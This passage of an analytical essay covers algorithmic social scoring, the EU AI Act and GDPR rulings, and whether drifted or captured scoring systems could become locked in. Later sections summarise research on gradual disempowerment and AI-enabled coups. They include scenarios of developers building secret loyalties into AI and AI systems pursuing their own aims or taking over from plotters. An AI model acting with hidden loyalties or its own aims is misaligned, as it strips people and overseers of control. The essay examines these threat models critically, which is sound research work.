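Outside reviewers, by contrast, were independent but relied on the operator for information. Australia's privacy regulator ran three relevant checks on the data matching, but used a type of check that gave it no power to demand documents. The Ombudsman could demand them but preferred to cooperate. The Royal Commission succeeded where these bodies had failed, partly because it could compel evidence and partly because it started after a change of government, when ministers had less reason to protect the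 scheme.

This suggests giving auditors direct access to the data and to a random sample of decisions. If the 95% figure from the earlier analysis still held in 2015, an auditor who recalculated 100 Robodebts by hand that year would have found the error almost immediately, whatever the departments said about their legal advice.

### The EU's ban on social scoring

All these remedies came after a system had started, but legislators can also ban some systems in advance. The European Union's AI Act has prohibited certain kinds of social scoring by governments and businesses since 2 February 2025. Since August 2025, regulators have been able to fine violators up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

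The ban in Article 5(1)(c) is narrower than its name suggests. An AI system must evaluate or classify people or groups "over a certain period of time". It must do so on the basis of their social behaviour, or of personal characteristics that are known, inferred or predicted. The resulting score must also lead to unfavourable treatment of at least one of two kinds:

- treatment in a social context unrelated to the one in which the data arose
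- treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour or its gravity.

A landlord who rejected tenants because of an AI score built from their conduct on public transport would probably meet the first condition. A city that used such a score to ban someone from all buses for a year because she once put her feet on a seat would probably meet the second.

The ban leaves many scores lawful. A bank can use relevant financial data to judge whether a customer will repay a loan, and an insurer can charge dangerous drivers more. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 confirm that evaluations for a specific and legitimate purpose can continue if they comply with other laws and the resulting treatment is justified. They also give examples of likely violations, such as a welfare agency estimating the risk of fraud from details with no apparent connection to it, like a spouse's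 nationality or behaviour on social media. The guidelines explain how the Commission reads the law, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

The Dutch risk model might well have fallen under the ban, since it learned from data and used nationality. Robodebt probably would not have, partly because it compared income records to recover income-related benefits, so the data and the decision belonged to the same context. Its calculation was also arithmetic that people had written, and the Act's definition of AI excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. A crude formula can therefore do a great deal of damage without counting as AI. Xiamen's published list of credits would probably fall outside the ban for the same reason, and also because it gives rewards.

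Other parts of the Act cover systems it permits but considers high-risk, including those that decide who receives essential public benefits. Their developers must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these duties, which were due to start in August 2026. Its proposal did not relax the ban on social scoring. The power to impose fines is recent, so there is little enforcement to show how well the ban works.

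### The Schufa ruling

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 on a case about Schufa, the German credit agency. It rejected the argument that a company producing a score makes no decisions because a bank or landlord decides what to do with the score.

A lender refused a woman a loan after Schufa gave it a poor assessment of her. She asked Schufa what it knew about her and how it had calculated her score. Schufa told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. The case concerned Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects.

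The court held that calculating the score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, people would be left without an explanation, because the lender making the formal decision couldn't explain the score, and the agency that could explain it would say that it had decided nothing. In the terms used earlier, the ruling attaches legal duties to real as well as formal authority.

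The GDPR allows such scoring if a contract makes it necessary, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person must be able to have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data. The company doesn't have to hand over the algorithm. If it claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides what to disclose.

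### When a lawful system drifts

The AI Act and the GDPR can apply to some kinds of drift. If a city used AI to build a travel score and later let landlords see it, the new use might meet the condition about unrelated contexts in the AI Act's ban on social scoring. The GDPR also limits the use of personal data for purposes incompatible with the original one. If penalties grew out of proportion to people's conduct, the ban's other condition might apply. For high-risk systems, the AI Act also requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but not after changes the developer planned and documented at the start. A system designed to keep learning could therefore change a good deal without another assessment.

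Neither law requires anyone to check whether the system still serves the goal that an authorised body adopted. The agency that deducts 55 points for a car trip, after two chambers agreed on 45, could still comply with both laws. It uses travel data for a travel policy, and ten extra points are hardly disproportionate. It could explain the deduction clearly to every driver and let an official review each complaint, but the official would correctly apply the figure of 55. If the law required both chambers to approve any change in advance, drivers could challenge an unapproved change in court without having to show that the agency had miscalculated anyone's score.

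## Could a drifted or captured system become impossible to reverse?

Robodebt ended because people could still take the government to court, officials eventually heeded legal advice, and the welfare agency could work out debts without the automated system. A drifted system would be much harder to reverse if those conditions no longer held. The extreme case is lock-in, where changing the value function is impossible or prohibitively difficult.

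The argument that ordinary drift could end in lock-in has several steps. People lose too much by staying out of the system, and it spreads from one part of life to others. Residents and officials lose the means to correct it. Whoever runs it stops needing their cooperation, and nothing outside the system breaks it up. There is good evidence for the early steps but much less for the later ones.

### The cost of staying out

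Cristianini and Scantamburlo use the term "gravitational pull" for the way some technologies draw in more and more of people's lives. A scheme may start out voluntary, but as more people join, staying out becomes a greater disadvantage, until joining is everyone's best choice given what everyone else is doing. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing course alone. For example, few businesses today can afford to stay off the internet, even though they are free to do so.

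Suppose a city offers residents a voluntary reliability score. Membership costs each resident the equivalent of €30 a month in effort and lost privacy, after any discounts. Staying out costs nothing at first, but once landlords get used to scores, they become suspicious of applicants without one. If *s* is the share of residents who have joined, staying out costs the equivalent of €60 × *s* a month.

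Joining is therefore cheaper only when more than half the city has joined. At 40% membership, staying out costs €24 a month and joining costs €30, so members leave until nobody is left. At 60%, staying out costs €36, so everyone else joins. Full membership and no membership are both stable. When everyone has joined, each resident pays €30 a month for a scheme that makes them all worse off, but anyone who left alone would pay €60.

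A temporary bonus can move the city from one outcome to the other. If the operator pays members €25 a month, joining becomes worthwhile once one resident in twelve has joined, and the operator can drop the bonus when membership passes half. Once everyone has joined, the operator can let the scheme drift until it is almost twice as burdensome, with the cost rising from €30 to nearly €60, before anyone has a reason to leave.

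By the same arithmetic, if a law against asking for scores cut the maximum cost of staying out from €60 to €20, leaving would be cheaper for everyone, and residents wouldn't need to coordinate. Coordination can also work, even for railway gauges, which *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) uses to illustrate how a single decision can steer an entire industry. Over two days in 1886, railways in the American South changed their gauge by moving one rail on about 11,500 miles of track so that trains could connect with the rest of the country.

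The pressure to join also depends on other people caring about the score, which may be why so few people joined China's voluntary city schemes. They offered rewards such as bus vouchers, and a landlord has no reason to be suspicious of someone who doesn't have a bus voucher.

### How the scope grows

Cristianini and Scantamburlo think a society is more likely to slide into algorithmic regulation through "mergers and drifts of related systems" than to adopt it openly. They expect this to begin with a national identity system, which can connect many sources of data, or with a score for one profession that later covers others.

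ORCID is a number that distinguishes researchers who share a name. Many journals require one, and it also links researchers to citation indices. Cristianini and Scantamburlo use it as an example of how everyone in their own profession could eventually have to accept a score. They call that outcome hypothetical, and ORCID itself still doesn't score anyone. The example is good evidence that an identifier can become compulsory without a public decision, but not that a score must follow.

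Credit records have spread further. Lenders used them to predict whether borrowers would repay, but employers, landlords and utility companies now ask for them too. The credit agency Experian warns job seekers that a bad report can keep them from getting a job. Some dating sites in China encouraged users to display scores from Sesame Credit, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba. Each new use gives people another reason to protect their record. In the city example, if employers' suspicion raised the maximum cost of staying out from €60 to €90, the tipping point would fall from half of residents to a third.

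Each landlord or employer decides separately, so no council votes on this kind of growth. Cristianini and Scantamburlo ask whether a private company whose endorsement became essential in this way would have the right to expel someone. But legislators can still reverse the spread. Washington state restricted employers' use of credit reports in 2007, and about ten other US states have done something similar.

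### Losing the ability to correct it

A system can discourage objections without banning them. Some Uber drivers put up with passengers' bad behaviour to avoid a retaliatory rating. In Suining, officials could easily have used the penalty for misinformation or libel against the scheme's critics. If complaining lowers a person's score, the operator will receive fewer complaints and may mistake the silence for approval.

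Officials can also lose the skill to govern without the system. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found some evidence of such a loss among doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations; afterwards, the rate fell to 22.4% in examinations done without AI. The study was observational, so something else may explain part of the fall. These doctors still used the skill regularly, whereas a welfare office that hasn't assessed a claim by hand for ten years may have no staff who can.

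Keeping a fallback makes an automated system much easier to reverse. England's government could abandon its exam algorithm quickly because every student already had a grade from a teacher. Without those grades, ministers would have had to choose between the algorithm and no results.

### Beliefs that reinforce themselves

People might also stop wanting to correct the system. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models and their users can lock each other into false beliefs. A model learns what people think and repeats it to them. They take its answer as independent confirmation, and the next version of the model learns from their increased confidence.

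In their mathematical version, one model and its users are all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user makes fresh but imprecise observations. *N* is the number of users plus the model, *λ*₁ is the weight the model gives to each user's belief, and *λ*₂ is the weight each user gives to the model's. If

(*N* − 1) × *λ*₁ × *λ*₂ > 1,

the group is certain to miss the truth, however long it keeps observing.

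The left side measures how much confidence returns after one round trip. Each unit of confidence in the model's answer adds *λ*₂ to every user's confidence, and *λ*₁ of each user's gain then returns to the model. With 100 users and both weights at 0.1, one unit returns. With both at 0.11, 1.21 units return, so recycled confidence grows by about a fifth each time, while fresh observations add only a steady amount. Errors from the first few observations soon outweigh everything people learn later.

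The condition gets easier to meet as the number of users grows, but a popular model would not necessarily lock in its users' errors. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group. They also acknowledge that fact-checking, and abilities a model gains without copying people, work against lock-in. Their proof concerns questions with a right answer, so it applies to values only by analogy.

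They also ran simulations in which a small language model played 100 people and an authority that everyone consulted. The people started with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for the young. The authority summarised everyone's opinions and passed the summary back. On a scale from 0 to 1, opinions on every topic eventually bunched near 0.1 or 0.9. On the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the average started near the middle and ended at about 0.9. But the same model played all the parts and had instructions about how much to trust the authority, and nobody received new evidence about the world. The simulations show that this feedback loop can produce extreme agreement under conditions much more favourable to it than real life.

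The data from real users are mixed. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in messages that about 167,000 people sent to two families of GPT models over a year. Variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of three updates to the models. Among the most active 1% of users, all six versions of the analysis pointed to less variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

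They don't know why the drops occurred and call their evidence preliminary. What people type to a chatbot is also a poor guide to what they believe, since someone may use it for narrower tasks without changing her mind. A randomised experiment would provide much better evidence.

A scoring system could create the same kind of loop. If a city sets the system's weights by surveying residents who learned from earlier weights what good conduct is, it will count its own influence as public support. This could happen even if the system's objective created no incentive to influence anyone.

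### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from one system to a whole society. It argues that institutions serve people reasonably well both because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because institutions need people to do the work, pay the taxes and staff the army and police. About 60% of US national output has gone to labour for over a century. If AI could do nearly all this work more cheaply, institutions would lose much of their reason to keep people healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. People would also be less able to steer institutions, because a strike achieves little when the employer doesn't need the strikers.

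This could happen without anyone planning it. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government may fear falling behind its rivals. Attempts to repair one institution can also weaken another. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could live without wages, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose influence over their own societies, and possibly the means to survive.

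Replacing workers with AI would remove a practical limit on harsh penalties in a scoring system. A government that bars a bus driver from work over a low score now loses her taxes and has to find another driver. If software drove the buses and AI companies paid the taxes, the government would lose almost nothing by barring her.

The best historical evidence comes from rentier states, whose governments are funded by oil or other rents instead of taxes on citizens. The worry that such governments can buy people's acquiescence without giving them a say is better supported than the worry that they will leave most people poor. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and describes most of their citizens as living in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where governments have used oil money to provide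 jobs and services.

Researchers disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for it to do so. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that a link appeared after the 1970s, when governments took control of oil profits from foreign companies. Norway stayed democratic, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. This supports the token-tax paper's advice to legislate early, before governments lose the incentive. But the paper's proposed tax on AI use would give the state another source of money that doesn't depend on its citizens' work, so the law would also have to protect people's claim on the revenue.

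### Would everyone lose control?

Critics mostly accept that AI could weaken ordinary people's bargaining power, but they doubt that it would disempower everyone. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a type of corporation for AI agents, responds that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. People will keep that formal authority, but their real authority depends on whether officials who no longer need voters still obey election results.

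In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic argues that owners of capital will receive the income from AI and can use it to decide what the economy produces. If developers can make AI do what people want, leaders of governments and AI companies would also have truthful AI advisers. These leaders are few enough to coordinate, so the critic finds it hard to see how they would all lose control. The critic guesses that everyone being disempowered despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

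The same critic does describe a scenario in which everyone loses. About 20 companies and several rival blocs sell AI systems that flatter their users and have aims of their own. People come to accept an AI spending resources on those aims. Those who object use AI less, so they fall behind, and some change their views to fit in. The critic found this scenario more convincing than expected. It requires AI that is misaligned enough to waste resources but not enough to seize power, and that condition may not last if AI systems are also working on alignment.

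Readers in the *Gradual Disempowerment* discussion on the forum LessWrong wanted a similarly concrete story. One asked what would stop a politician from winning an election by promising to feed people instead of building monuments to AI. A co-author of the paper replied that serious disempowerment could occur without a complete breakdown of the safeguards the reader had in mind, and expected limits on AI rights to give way first. Another reply to critics, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, argues that readers follow the economic argument but avoid its implications for states and culture. Some readers may do this, but that isn't evidence that the implications are correct.

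Critics also point out that gradual harm leaves time to respond. This is less reassuring given that Robodebt, an automated welfare scheme, ran for over four years in a country with a free press and independent courts. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* (2026) asks whether societies are already too poor at recognising such problems for corrective feedback to work. Robodebt suggests that correction still works, but slowly.

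### Capture by a small group

The outcome critics consider more likely, in which a few people keep control, would hardly reassure everyone else. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who seize power have always needed others to cooperate. In Moscow in 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. AI could replace soldiers and officials who might refuse. Davidson and colleagues worry about leaders who replace staff with AI loyal to them personally, developers who build secret loyalties into widely used systems, and small groups with sole access to the most capable AI.

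Automating the work of officials generally removes chances to stop an unlawful order, because fewer people are left who could refuse to carry it out. Suppose an order needs 20 officials, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing. All 20 will comply only about 12% of the time. If automation cuts the number to three, all three will comply about 73% of the time. Both figures are rough, since real officials influence one another.

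A group that controlled a society's value function could also keep control subtly, without arresting anyone. It could lower the scores of people who organise against it, or of their friends, and raise those of judges and journalists who cause no trouble.

Something like capture has happened on a small scale. During the pandemic, people in China needed a green health code on their phones to travel and enter buildings. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou gave red codes to 1,317 customers of rural banks that had frozen their deposits, which stopped many of them from travelling there to protest. The published purpose of the codes was still disease control. The customers shared their experiences online, Chinese media reported the story, and the city's disciplinary authorities punished five officials. The case shows that a few officials can easily turn such a system against critics and that higher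 authorities can correct them, but no one could correct the misuse if the national leadership had ordered it.

*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) warns that a state's emergency use of AI can become permanent authority unless the rules provide a way to reverse it. It recommends that emergency systems expire automatically, that governments report publicly on how they use them, and that independent boards can revoke permission. Health codes began as an emergency measure, and Suzhou's short-lived addition of a civility code to its health app is an example of the danger.

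People who capture a system may later lose control of it to the AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that anyone who seizes power with AI has to trust it, because using people to supervise it would bring back officials who might refuse orders. If the AI's aims differed from the plotters', they would have made it much easier for the AI to take over.

### Could AI make a regime permanent?

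Dictators die, and their successors often want something else. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI able to do all human mental work could remove this and other causes of change. An institution could store an exact description of its values in many places and correct any copying errors. If each of three copies has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being corrupted at a particular point, a majority will be wrong there about three times in a million. The institution could also keep copies of the original AI systems, consult them about new situations, and have them test their successors for changed values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an institution with no rivals strong enough to overthrow it could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

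This argument is about what would be technically possible, so it doesn't show that anyone is likely to build such an institution. It also assumes AI that reliably follows its instructions. Holden Karnofsky used lock-in to argue that this century could be the most important in history, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* he called lock-in a weak point of his argument and described his main treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

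Preserving a value function exactly also doesn't preserve what it rewards. A perfect copy of a tariff written for petrol cars will still penalise electric ones. Finnveden and colleagues answer that the stored AI systems could work out how the founders' aims apply to a new situation. Today's scoring formulas can't do that, so an unchangeable formula would probably keep drifting in its effects, and people would have lost the ability to fix it.

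### What could still break it

Jedlička objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes the danger worse but very little that slows it. People interpret what is happening to them and organise against it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects more such conflict, possibly between people whose living depends on AI and people who have lost theirs to it. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden upheaval that could come before advanced AI does, caused by people's expectations of it.

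His criticism weakens the claim that societies will slide passively into lock-in, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. The British government sent troops against the machine-breakers, and the machines stayed in use. The screenwriters won their rules partly because studios still needed scripts from them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that kind of dependence to disappear.

Rival states and companies make worldwide lock-in harder. Jedlička points out that the United States, China and the European Union regulate AI very differently, and he expects them to keep diverging. People in one country can see alternatives in another, and some can move there. But rivalry offers less protection inside a single country, as North Korea's survival since 1948 shows. Rivalry also gives each government a reason to automate faster than the others.

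Leaks can also lead to correction. Facebook's users learned its weights from leaked internal documents, and Robodebt's history came out because officials had kept records of the advice they ignored. A system that employs fewer people has fewer potential whistleblowers, although its logs may hold more evidence for anyone who obtains them.

The system might also fail by its own standards. If people learn to fake good conduct and are afraid to report problems, its data will get worse, and so will its decisions. That may force a change, but a government can keep operating on bad data for a long time. Soviet planners relied for decades on production figures that factory managers had inflated.

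Past regimes have looked permanent shortly before they fell. In January 1989, East Germany's leader, Erich Honecker, said that the Berlin Wall could still be standing in 50 or even 100 years. It opened that November. The economist Timur Kuran attributed such surprises to people hiding what they think. When everyone pretends to support a government, each person underestimates how many others oppose it, and a few visible protests can bring the rest into the open. A scoring system that rewards silence could therefore be much weaker than even its operator thinks.

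That is a good reason to doubt predictions of permanence, but East Germany's government also depended on people who could refuse. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and local officials and commanders held back their forces. A government that had automated those jobs might not have been restrained in this way, so the regimes that fell in 1989 are weaker evidence about how long an automated one would last.
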